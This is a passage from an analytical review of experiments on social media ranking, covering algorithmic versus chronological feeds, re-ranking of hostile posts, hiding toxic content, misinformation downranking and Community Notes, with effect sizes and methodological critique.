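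The part of the experiment that turned the algorithm off had 3,759 people, compared with 1,206 in the part that found an effect. It would very probably have detected a reversal of 0.12, so a small sample does not explain why it found no effect.

Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation, although Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) found in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that re-ordering feeds by content reduced it slightly. Neither switch changed people's reported well-being. A move towards conservative positions is not a harm in itself, and many people would welcome it. The switching experiment shows that a ranking algorithm can change political opinions within weeks without making people feel noticeably worse about the other side. It doesn't show that ranking by engagement caused the change, since the company could have had other aims for its algorithm.

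### Accounts that people keep following

To look for an explanation, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations.

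People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but people who switched away from it did not stop following such accounts. The proposed explanation is that users follow accounts they discover through the algorithm, then keep seeing those accounts' posts in any feed, including a chronological one.

To isolate this effect, the researchers compared the chronological feeds that people in each group would have seen at the end of the experiment. Among people who started without the algorithm, those who then spent seven weeks with it had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed without it, a difference of 9 percentage points. This difference came entirely from the accounts they followed.

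This means that turning the algorithm on changes the feed more than turning it off. As a simplified example, suppose conservative accounts supply 15% of a user's chronological feed. The user turns on the algorithm and follows some new accounts, which would raise that share to 24%. The algorithm's own selection adds another 3 points, bringing the total to 27%. Turning the algorithm off only lowers the share to 24%, because the user still follows the new accounts.

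The asymmetry could have other explanations. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older than the rest, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but the groups could still differ in ways that no survey recorded. Someone who seeks out a chronological feed may care more about controlling what they see, and may react differently when they lose that control. The experiment also didn't turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, so while there is good evidence that people keep following the accounts, the persistence of their opinions is an inference.

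### What the null results leave open

Let Y(past, present) stand for a person's attitudes, given whether the algorithm was on or off in the past and whether it is on now. Guess and colleagues compared Y(on, off) with Y(on, on) and found no significant difference. Measuring the algorithm's effect over the years would require comparing Y(on, on) with Y(off, off), the attitudes people would have if they had never had the algorithm. If its influence persists after it is switched off, Y(on, off) and Y(on, on) can be equal while both are far from Y(off, off).

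Nyhan and colleagues had already warned that increasing like-minded content might worsen polarisation more than reducing it would help. For ethical reasons, they tested only a reduction. They also said that their design could not measure the cumulative effects of years on Facebook, though they found no sign that the effect of the reduction differed between newer and long-time users.

Persistent follows can't explain all of the Facebook results, however. Nyhan and colleagues downranked posts from friends, groups and pages that users were already connected to, so those connections could no longer keep the feed as it was, but attitudes still did not change. Participants still saw 92 like-minded posts a day, which may have been enough to maintain their attitudes. Political posts also made up only 6.9% of the median American user's feed.

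The experiments also lasted only three months, so their null results rule out rapid changes in polarisation but are much weaker evidence against slow ones. Stray and colleagues estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year on the 100-point scale. If Facebook's ranking had caused all of this growth, and removing it reversed the trend at the same speed, polarisation would fall by 0.15 points in three months. The smallest change that Nyhan and colleagues could detect was 0.019 standard deviations, or about 0.6 points if the standard deviation is 30 points. Even their very large experiment would therefore have missed an effect that accounted for the entire national trend.

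The experiments also changed the feeds of very few people. About 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month in late 2020, so the 23,377 participants in the like-minded experiment were roughly one in 10,000. Removing reshares from a few thousand feeds does not stop a rumour from spreading among everyone else, and the participants' friends kept their usual rankings. The experiments therefore tested how a feed affects an individual reader, and left out most of the feedback through share counts that makes misinformation compound. Milli and colleagues note that such experiments also miss any influence of ranking on what people post.

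### Followed accounts as part of the state

The accounts a person follows are a good example of the state in a Markov decision process, because today's ranking changes them and they affect every later feed. A platform that replaced its algorithm tomorrow would still start from the follow lists that the old one helped to create.

If engineers added each user's follow list to the table of posts that Tabibian and colleagues use, a consequential ranking model could count the later posts that a new follow brings in. For example, suppose two posts are equally misleading, but 2% of new readers follow the account behind the first and hardly any follow the account behind the second. If the first account publishes ten similar posts a day, each new follower could receive 300 more over the next month. Showing its post to 100 new readers would therefore add two followers and lead to about 600 later deliveries.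 A score based on the post alone would treat the two posts as equally harmful.

The X experiment provides evidence from real users of this lasting effect. But a platform could account for much of it without planning. It could predict the probability that a post wins its author a new follower, multiply that by the author's average harm score, and add the result to the post's own score. None of these experiments compared this approach with planning.

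## Do feeds re-ranked against hostility make people less polarised?

In the two main experiments, re-ranking feeds against hostility made people slightly less polarised, by one to three points on a 100-point scale. Both kept most of the platform's selection of posts and moved hostile posts down or constructive ones up, which tests the effect of ranking more directly than switching the algorithm off. When other researchers hid toxic posts altogether, people used the platforms less and, in a second experiment, reported more anxiety and depression.

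### Re-ordering a feed without the platform's help

When someone opens X in a web browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's servers and displays them in the order they arrive. A browser extension, which is a small program that the user installs, can intercept the batch before it reaches the screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how to build an experiment on this:

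1. The extension captures the batch and sends the posts to the researchers' own server.
2. Classifiers on the server score each post. For example, a small model can pick out the political posts, and a large language model can then rate how hostile they are.
3. The server puts the posts in a new order and the extension displays them, sometimes with a short survey made to look like a post.

The control group's posts usually take the same route but come back in their original order. When they do, both groups wait equally long for their feeds, so a difference between the groups can't be due to the delay.

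Moving posts down this way is easy, but moving posts up is harder because the extension can access only what the platform has already selected. If the platform selects for engagement, the extension can promote only engaging posts. Researchers can get around this by inserting posts from accounts they monitor or from other participants' feeds. The method works in browsers but not in phone apps. Like the Meta experiments, it can't test what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once.

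### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In July and August 2024, the same team tested the method on 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reported the first results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

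A language model checked each political post for the eight anti-democratic attitudes in Jia and colleagues' scoring system, such as hostility to the other party. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. In the first three days, before anyone's feed changed, about a third of the posts people saw were political, and about a third of those were hostile.

The researchers then ran two experiments side by side for a week, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved all hostile posts far down the feed, though people who scrolled far enough could still reach them. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the user's own politics. The control groups kept their original feeds, with the same delay of about three seconds and the same surveys in equivalent positions. About 74% of participants said afterwards that they had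 noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few answered the surveys with the experiment's purpose in mind.

The table shows differences from the relevant control group. Apart from the first row, all figures are points on a scale from 0 to 100, and all are statistically significant.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
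| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The final survey's results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of moving hostile posts down runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the real effect could be close to zero. But the second experiment changed feelings by a similar amount in the opposite direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation for both results.

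The emotional effects were short-lived. In the final survey, which asked about the whole week, participants' anger and sadness did not differ significantly, and neither experiment changed how calm or excited people felt. The in-feed results fit what Milli and colleagues found in Twitter's ordinary ranking. Among political tweets, those the algorithm chose expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than the most recent ones and made readers 0.37 standard deviations angrier.

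The two experiments had similar effects despite very different changes in exposure. Before the intervention, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them (10.6%) hostile. A 91% cut removes about 15 of these, while a 23% increase adds about four. If those averages are a fair guide, each added post had roughly four times the effect of each post moved down. The added posts all took the user's own side, and attacks on the other party by one's own side may be especially effective at making people dislike that party. Hostility may also have diminishing effects, or the estimates may be too noisy for this comparison to mean much.

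Participants had to have some politics in their feeds, and the researchers asked them to use X every day and only in a browser. They were therefore heavily exposed to the re-ranking, and during an election campaign. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the effects last.

### Five rankers on three platforms

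The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested several designs for longer. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose ranking algorithms, chose three with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for people in the treatment groups. The sample had 9,386 people, with about 2,700 in the control group and between 1,300 and 1,450 for each of the five rankers:

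- *Uprank Bridging* re-ordered posts and comments by the average of six scores from Perspective, a set of text classifiers made by Google's Jigsaw unit. The scores measure reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same average but subtracted points for abuse and for manipulative rhetoric, such as scapegoating and fearmongering.
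- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that clash with political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. It also chose posts in which a source the user would normally agree with took a different view.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
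- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, matched to topics the user had been seeing. These made up at most 15% of a person's daily posts.

The first two rankers can order the same posts differently. Suppose one post tells a moving personal story while insulting the other party, and averages 0.5 for the six constructive qualities, 0.6 for manipulative rhetoric and 0.6 for abuse. A polite but dull post averages 0.3, 0 and 0 on the same measures. Uprank Bridging puts the insulting post first because 0.5 is higher than 0.3. The second ranker subtracts half of each negative average, so the insulting post scores −0.1 and the polite one, still at 0.3, comes first. In practice, both rankers moved posts by about 30% of the length of a batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

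Stray and colleagues planned in advance to combine all five rankers for their main result. Their polarisation index, which averages the feeling thermometer with how comfortable people are having friends from each party, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap on the thermometer alone fell by 1.5 points. An index of people's experiences on the platforms, such as feeling a meaningful connection or seeing something bad for the world, got worse by 0.038 standard deviations. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

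The table gives the results for each ranker. The first two columns of figures are in standard deviations and the others in minutes a day. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
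| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| All five, as published | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

Only two rankers, Add News and the one that also moved toxic posts down, reduced polarisation significantly when analysed individually. The experiment was too small to show that these two worked better than the others. Comparing the two Perspective rankers suggests that demoting hostile posts reduces polarisation more than promoting constructive ones, but that difference could also be due to chance. Add News was designed mainly to improve people's knowledge of the news, but there is no sign that it did.

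The published totals for time appear to describe only two of the five rankers, because they match separate estimates for the two Perspective rankers almost to the last digit. This is probably because the statistical model compares people only if they joined on the same day and their treatment periods started on the same date. For most of the control group, that date was in September, when only the Perspective rankers were running. The other three started in October. A plain average of the five separate estimates gives changes in the same directions as the published totals, but smaller: −0.29 minutes a day on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit.

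### How firm is the fall in polarisation?

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 45% are missing from the sample, mostly because they removed it within a week. These losses should not favour any of the rankers, because everyone's feed stayed unaltered for at least the first two weeks. But they do limit who the results apply to, because the people who stayed were willing to let researchers record their feeds for months, and 62% of them were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

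Survey drop-out matters more, because someone who answered only the first survey can't show a change. The findings on attitudes therefore rest on the 53% who answered at least one later survey, or about 5,000 people. The survey before the election drew 5,700 responses and the final one in January drew 3,739. The response rate for each ranker was within about two percentage points of the control group's. Stray and colleagues also found that characteristics such as education, party and initial polarisation predicted who would respond about equally well with and without treatment. These similarities make serious bias less likely, although people could still have left for reasons the surveys didn't record.

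The treatment was also shorter than the "six months" in the paper's summary suggests. By the final survey, the Perspective rankers had been running for about four months and the other three rankers for just over three months, or less than three months on Facebook. By the survey before the election, those other rankers had been altering Facebook feeds for only one to two weeks. The main estimate combines both surveys, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew or faded.

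Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If ten independent outcomes all had no real effect, there would be a 40% chance of at least one appearing significant at the 5% level. A strict correction for ten tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.005. The worsening of people's experience would still meet that threshold, but the fall in polarisation would not, because its p-value is about 0.02. The 1.5-point fall on the thermometer has a p-value of about 0.06, so it isn't significant at the 5% level even without a correction.

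About half of the change in the index came from people feeling warmer towards the other party, and the rest from feeling cooler towards their own. Neither effect is significant on its own. Critics could reasonably say that making people like their own side less does not bring anyone together, though weaker partisanship may still be welcome.

The estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect. It is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would provide, because the rankers shared a control group. But polarisation was the main target of four of the five designs, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found an improvement with a different sample. A small real effect seems more likely than none, though this experiment alone doesn't settle it.

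The size of the effect on a platform that adopted such a ranker is harder to judge. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants averaged roughly nine minutes a day across the three sites. About half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media in total. Even if they overestimated their use, most of what they saw was probably unaltered. In the X experiment, participants had the site open in the foreground for an average of 44 minutes a day.

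### Hiding toxic posts completely

Hiding toxic posts altogether is a harsher approach than downranking them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, did this for six weeks on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), 742 people installed their extension. In a January 2023 draft, the researchers reported that the classifier labelled as toxic 6.6% of the content users would have seen.

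People who saw less toxicity spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found evidence that toxic posts make people curious, which would explain how unpleasant posts can still hold attention. A platform paid by advertisers therefore has a reason to leave such posts where they are.

In a second experiment, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), two of the same researchers and others tested whether hiding toxic content makes users better off. Their extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that at least a third of human raters would be expected to call toxic. For half of the treated users, it also hid posts that portrayed opponents as inferior or less than human. One control group saw everything, and another had a similar proportion of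 posts hidden at random.

After six weeks, toxic content had fallen from 7.75% of what people saw to 0.05%, but symptoms of anxiety and depression had risen by 0.15 standard deviations. On the standard questionnaires, this was an increase of 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression. The proportion of people above the usual cut-off for moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points, from 31% at the start.

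Random hiding had no such effect, so gaps in the feed do not explain the result. The researchers think hiding toxic posts also cut people off from others. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and symptoms rose more among people whose feeds contained more posts from personal acquaintances. Symptoms rose by about 0.2 standard deviations among people who mainly used Facebook or X, compared with 0.01 among those who mainly used Reddit, where people tend to follow topics instead of friends. An insult in a friend's post may be part of an argument that the user wants to know about. People also became less inclined to think they had more good qualities than others, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

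This is a single, fairly small experiment. The main analysis covers 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although treatment did not affect who stayed. The researchers added the loneliness questions only after the main survey in the first of two waves, so fewer people answered them. However, mental health was the registered main outcome, both waves gave similar results, and symptoms were still higher at twelve weeks. The finding is worth taking seriously until someone repeats the experiment.

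Downranking hostile posts may not harm mental health. The ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that moved toxic posts down changed well-being by only 0.003 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about −0.05 to +0.06. That seems to exclude a harm of 0.15, though the survey asked about cheerfulness and energy, not symptoms. One plausible reason for the difference between hiding and downranking is that users can still find a demoted argument between friends. Another is that re-ranking removed much less toxicity from view. Nobody has compared the two methods in the same experiment.

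The hiding experiment is also a warning about how to define harm to welfare in a consequential ranking model. If harm were measured by the number of toxic posts shown, the change from 7.75% to 0.05% would have counted as an almost complete success.

### The effects on one scale

Stray and colleagues found a fall of 1.5 points in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. They describe this as similar to the 2.1-point change that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure measures warmth towards the other party alone. Expressing both changes in standard deviations allows a fairer comparison. For the X experiment, the table assumes that ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 25 points.

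| Change to the feed | What it affected | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down on X | Warmth towards the other party | +0.08 |
| Hostile posts added on X | Warmth towards the other party | −0.10 |
| Five rankers combined | Warmth towards the other party and comfort with its supporters as friends | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Five rankers combined | Gap on the feeling thermometer | −0.04 (p = 0.06) |
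| Five rankers combined | Experience on the platforms | −0.04 |
| Toxic posts hidden | Symptoms of anxiety and depression | +0.15 |

On the most comparable measures, the X experiment changed feelings towards the other party about three times as much as the five rankers did. The larger dose could explain this, as could the choice of people with political feeds or the timing of the surveys, which in the X experiment came the day after a week of treatment.

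The thermometer gap in the fourth row fell by more than the published index did (0.027), apparently because Stray and colleagues averaged several standardised answers without rescaling the average. They also cite an earlier Facebook experiment by Ro'ee Levy, in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side and polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations.

All these effects on polarisation are small, but Nyhan and colleagues' experiment with like-minded sources on Facebook was large enough to detect effects of this size. If the measures are roughly comparable, low statistical power alone doesn't explain why it found none. What posts say about the other side may matter more than which side they come from.

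### Are shifts this small worth having?

Stray and colleagues note that a fall of 1.5 points would undo about two and a half years of growth in American affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues compare their effect to about three years of change. The effects sound large in these comparisons because the yearly trend is so small. The average gap between people's feelings towards the two parties was about 40 points, and the rankers would have reduced it to about 39.

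A small average effect could still matter across a large population. An average fall of 1.5 points could result if one person in 20 narrowed their gap by 30 points and nobody else changed. Effects did not differ clearly by party, sex or ethnicity, so there is no evidence that this happened, but the average alone can't rule it out.

A ranking change also has an advantage over most other methods of reducing polarisation, because a platform can alter everyone's feed at once and leave the change in place. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which methods such as showing people a video or arranging a conversation reduced the gap by an average of 5.4 points. Those effects tend to wear off, and somebody has to reach each person individually.

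The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* goes further and calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and potentially compounding. Neither experiment shows this, because nobody surveyed participants after the extension stopped working and the combined estimate hides any trend during the study. The team also expects larger effects if a platform adopts one of its rankers, because the change would reach phones, less polarised people would share less polarising material, and writers would adapt to the new incentives. The first is likely. The other two are plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't measure them.

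The more serious doubt is whether warmer feelings lead to anything else. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not change support for partisan violence or empathy with the other party. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find only limited evidence that affective polarisation weakens democratic norms. If those scholars are right, warming feelings by a point or two on the thermometer would make politics slightly more pleasant and do little for democracy. That may still be worth doing if users and platforms lose almost nothing by it.

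### Does reducing hostility cost engagement?

Hiding toxic posts reduced engagement in the 2022 experiment. The evidence on re-ranking is more favourable, but it is less clear than the title of the Challenge team's article implies.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, daily sessions, reposts or likes, but the rates in the table below all moved in a direction unfavourable to a platform.

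| | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Likes per post seen, hostile posts moved down | 4.96% | 4.15% |
| Reposts per post seen, hostile posts moved down | 0.74% | 0.46% |
| Likes per post seen, hostile posts added | 4.48% | 5.46% |
| Reposts per post seen, hostile posts added | 0.52% | 1.07% |

The first row shows a fall of 16% and the second a fall of 38%. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance in an experiment this small, yet platforms make decisions based on much smaller ones, such as Pinterest's 0.36% rise in successful sessions. A week-long experiment with a few hundred people can't show that the commercial cost of re-ranking is low enough for a company to accept.

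The larger experiment is more informative. Its published totals seem to describe the two Perspective rankers, under which time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit but rose by about 11% on X. Total time across the three sites fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, which is not significant at the 5% level. Nobody knows why X differed. Its ranking at the time may not have been very good at keeping people on the site, so a change made for other reasons happened to help. The rise on X is a counterexample to the assumption that every platform has already found the most engaging feed and can only lose engagement by changing it.

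There is also no sign that the rankers that reduced polarisation more also reduced total time more. The two that reduced polarisation most, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", reduced total time by an estimated 0.03 and 0.06 minutes a day, compared with 0.30 and 0.26 for the two that reduced it least, "Diverse Approval" and "Uprank Bridging". With only five rankers and such imprecise estimates, this can't establish that depolarising feeds lose little time, but it gives no support to the idea that a larger reduction in polarisation must mean a larger loss of time.

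Piccardi and colleagues found a possible reason why re-ranking might reduce engagement only slightly. In their data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, a feed could replace hostile political posts with calmer ones and lose little engagement. This is consistent with the finding that toxic posts attract attention, because much toxicity has nothing to do with politics, and Piccardi and colleagues compared political posts with each other instead of hiding some of them.

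The downsides may fall more on users than on platforms. Add News reduced polarisation without a clear change in total time, but the people who received it rated their experience 0.068 standard deviations lower, a larger fall than in their polarisation. They may have found the news depressing, or missed posts they would rather have seen. The ranker that demoted toxic posts is more promising, since it reduced polarisation by about the same amount with no significant change in reported experience.

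### None of the rankers planned ahead

Every ranker in these experiments used one-step re-ranking, and some also added or removed posts. Each scored posts by what they contained or how both parties would probably receive them, then applied a fixed rule. Add News used a person's viewing history to choose topics, but it didn't predict how an article would change what that person thought or read later. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether planning would reduce polarisation further.

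A browser extension could test part of this by comparing two rankers that change the feed by the same amount, one of which demotes a hostile account's posts only while the user seems likely to follow that account. But with only a few thousand participants, it couldn't test whether planning ahead stops a rumour from spreading.

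## Does downranking misinformation reduce exposure and false belief?

When a platform downranks misinformation, people probably see less of it, but there is little evidence that they end up with fewer false beliefs. Exposure, sharing and belief are separate outcomes, and one can change a lot while another barely changes. For example, someone can read the tap water rumour without sharing it, or share it as a joke without believing it.

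Sharing is easier to measure than exposure or belief, but it is a poor guide to what people see. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites an American study of clicks on Facebook links. Fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, but 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

### Facebook's penalty for repeat sharers

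In late 2016, Facebook launched a programme in which outside fact-checkers rate stories. Facebook later began to downrank pages, groups and websites that repeatedly shared stories rated false, and in 2021 it extended the penalty to individual accounts (*Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*, 2021). A staff member told a journalist that two strikes within 90 days could trigger the penalty. This method is one-step re-ranking with a score based on the sharer's record.

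Outsiders can't see how many views a post gets, so *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites* uses likes, shares and comments as a proxy. It compares engagement when an account was probably under the penalty with engagement at other times:

| Who faced the penalty | Median change in engagement per post or article |
|---|---|
| Groups that announced they were under it | −16% |
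| 138 groups with two or more false links in 90 days | −31% |
| 275 websites with two or more false articles in 90 days | −41% |
| 168 websites, using a different list of fact-checks | −47% |

Facebook did not assign the penalty at random, so engagement might have fallen anyway after a burst of popular false stories. An earlier study by Théro and Vincent makes that explanation less likely. It found that engagement with Facebook pages fell by about 50% after a second strike, while groups, which the policy did not yet cover, showed no such drop. Groups showed a drop only after Facebook extended the policy to them in 2021.

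However, total engagement with the penalised groups did not fall over the year. Engagement with the websites rose and then fell, but it did the same on Twitter, which had no such partnership with fact-checkers. Group administrators could also cancel a strike by deleting the offending post. Tech Policy Press describes a similar outcome for Facebook's policy on vaccine misinformation, after which anti-vaccine content declined and then recovered.

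Ranking may not explain the whole drop per post either, because fact-checks can also change what users do. In *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022) showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party. Users randomly assigned to see fact-checks as well shared the statements about 45% less, although nobody's feed was changed. For *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cagé, Gallo and colleagues worked with the news agency AFP for 18 months and collected data on 944 hoaxes. According to the publication Indicator, they found that Facebook's programme can reduce the reach of false stories, and that part of the reduction may come from users' behaviour rather than algorithmic penalties.

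### YouTube's borderline videos

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Up to nine outside reviewers judge each video in a sample, and machine-learning models extend their judgements to the rest. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* estimates that by autumn 2019, the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70%.

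Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube’s promotion of conspiracy videos*, checked this from outside the company. From October 2018 to February 2020, they collected the recommendations that followed the newest video on each of more than 1,000 news and information channels. They used a classifier to estimate what proportion of the recommended videos promoted conspiracy theories. This proportion peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% around June 2019. Weighted towards recommendations that followed popular videos, the proportion rebounded after May 2019 and ended only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the changes.

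These figures don't contradict YouTube's, because YouTube measured watch time and Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations to logged-out users. Both comparisons start near the peak of what Faddoul and colleagues call a conspiracy boom, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. YouTube rarely recommended videos on the three topics it had named in public (a flat earth, miracle cures and 9/11), but it still regularly recommended other conspiracy videos, including some about QAnon.

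### How Community Notes decides what to show

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with a system based on X's Community Notes (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, *The trust-consensus paradox*, 2025). Community Notes favours user-written notes that appeal to people on both sides. Neither Meta nor X automatically downranks a post that receives a note, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), so notes provide a comparison with downranking.

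Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out X's main display rule. Other users score a note 0, 0.5 or 1, and a model breaks each score down as follows:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model estimates all of these numbers from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. A note appears only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

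Suppose half the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the other half have a viewpoint of −1, and the first two terms add up to 0.3 for everyone. If one side rates a note 1 and the other side rates it 0, the model gives the note a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.2. That note stays hidden. If both sides give another note an average of 0.9, its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.6.

Even the second note needs enough ratings before it can appear. The model pulls a note's helpfulness towards zero, as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero. With k real ratings, the second note's helpfulness is 0.6 × k/(k + 9), which reaches 0.40 only at 18 ratings. This protects against small groups of coordinated raters but delays notes. About 9% of notes on X ever appear, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta reports showing 6%. Laprevotte found that a third of the notes that failed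 only the helpfulness test had good enough ratings but too few of them.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) finds a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note on a health post, and another 7.2 hours before ratings produce a verdict on the note. For 87.9% of these notes, the ratings never produce a verdict.

### What notes do to sharing and views

In X's own randomised test, notes made users 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated the effect on whole posts without the company's help. They tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 and compared each of the 6,757 that received a displayed note with a weighted average of posts that had developed in the same way but whose proposed notes never appeared.

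| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

After a note appeared, sharing fell more than three times as much as exposure did. A study that measured only reposts would have greatly overstated how well notes keep false posts out of sight. But anyone who saw a post after its note appeared could also see the correction, which is an advantage over downranking.

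The gap between the two columns comes from delays in adding notes. Notes that appeared within 12 hours reduced a post's total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took more than 47 hours reduced them by 0.1%. The slowest notes seemed to draw attention to old posts, whose later views grew 13.6% more than expected.

A larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, found similar results. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) collected data on 237,180 posts and compared posts that received a displayed note with similar ones that didn't. Once a note appeared, it reduced further reposts by 61.2%, but it reduced the post's total reposts by only 14.9%. On average, a post received half its reposts within about 6.25 hours, whereas the median displayed note took 18.1 hours to appear.

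A rough formula reproduces most of this pattern:

total reduction = reduction after the note × share of reposts still to come

If the number of reposts still to come halves every 6.25 hours, 13% remain when a note appears after 18.1 hours. Cutting those by 61.2% would reduce total reposts by 8%, close to the median reduction of 10.1% that Chuai and colleagues report. A note that appears after two hours, when 80% of reposts remain, would reduce the total by 49%. Their simulation gives 52.3% if all notes appear at that point. An earlier version of the study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), found that late notes also prevent a smaller share of the remaining reposts. Notes that appeared after 4–8 hours cut later reposts by 68.0%, compared with 46.1% for those that took 20–24 hours.

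Neither study assigned notes at random. A note appears when many people have rated it, which may be when interest in the post is about to fade anyway. Both teams matched posts carefully and found no effect in placebo tests, so this timing probably doesn't explain much of the result.

Notes reach too few posts to have much effect on the whole platform. Laprevotte cites a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one. If all these posts were misleading and equally popular, a 14.9% reduction in reposts of the other 9% would lower total reposts of misleading posts by 1.3%. This could explain why another analysis by Chuai and colleagues, described in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), found no effect of notes on engagement with misinformation.

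Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those behind several notes that X has already displayed. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule displayed 35,945 that X had not. Raters judged these about as helpful as the notes that only X displayed. But when both systems displayed a note, the rule displayed it a median of only 0.9 hours earlier. Much of the delay comes before there are any ratings, and a display rule can't shorten that part.

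Notes can also lead authors to delete their posts, which neither labels nor downranking can force. Chuai and colleagues found that a displayed note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. A study described by the University of Rochester found that authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts whose notes remained private.

### Why the average effect on belief is probably small

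Budak and colleagues argue that the public overestimates how much false content people see. Around the 2016 American election, untrustworthy websites accounted for 5.9% of visits to news sites. When researchers included television, fake news sites made up 0.1% of the media Americans consumed. Exposure is also concentrated. During that election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious sites.

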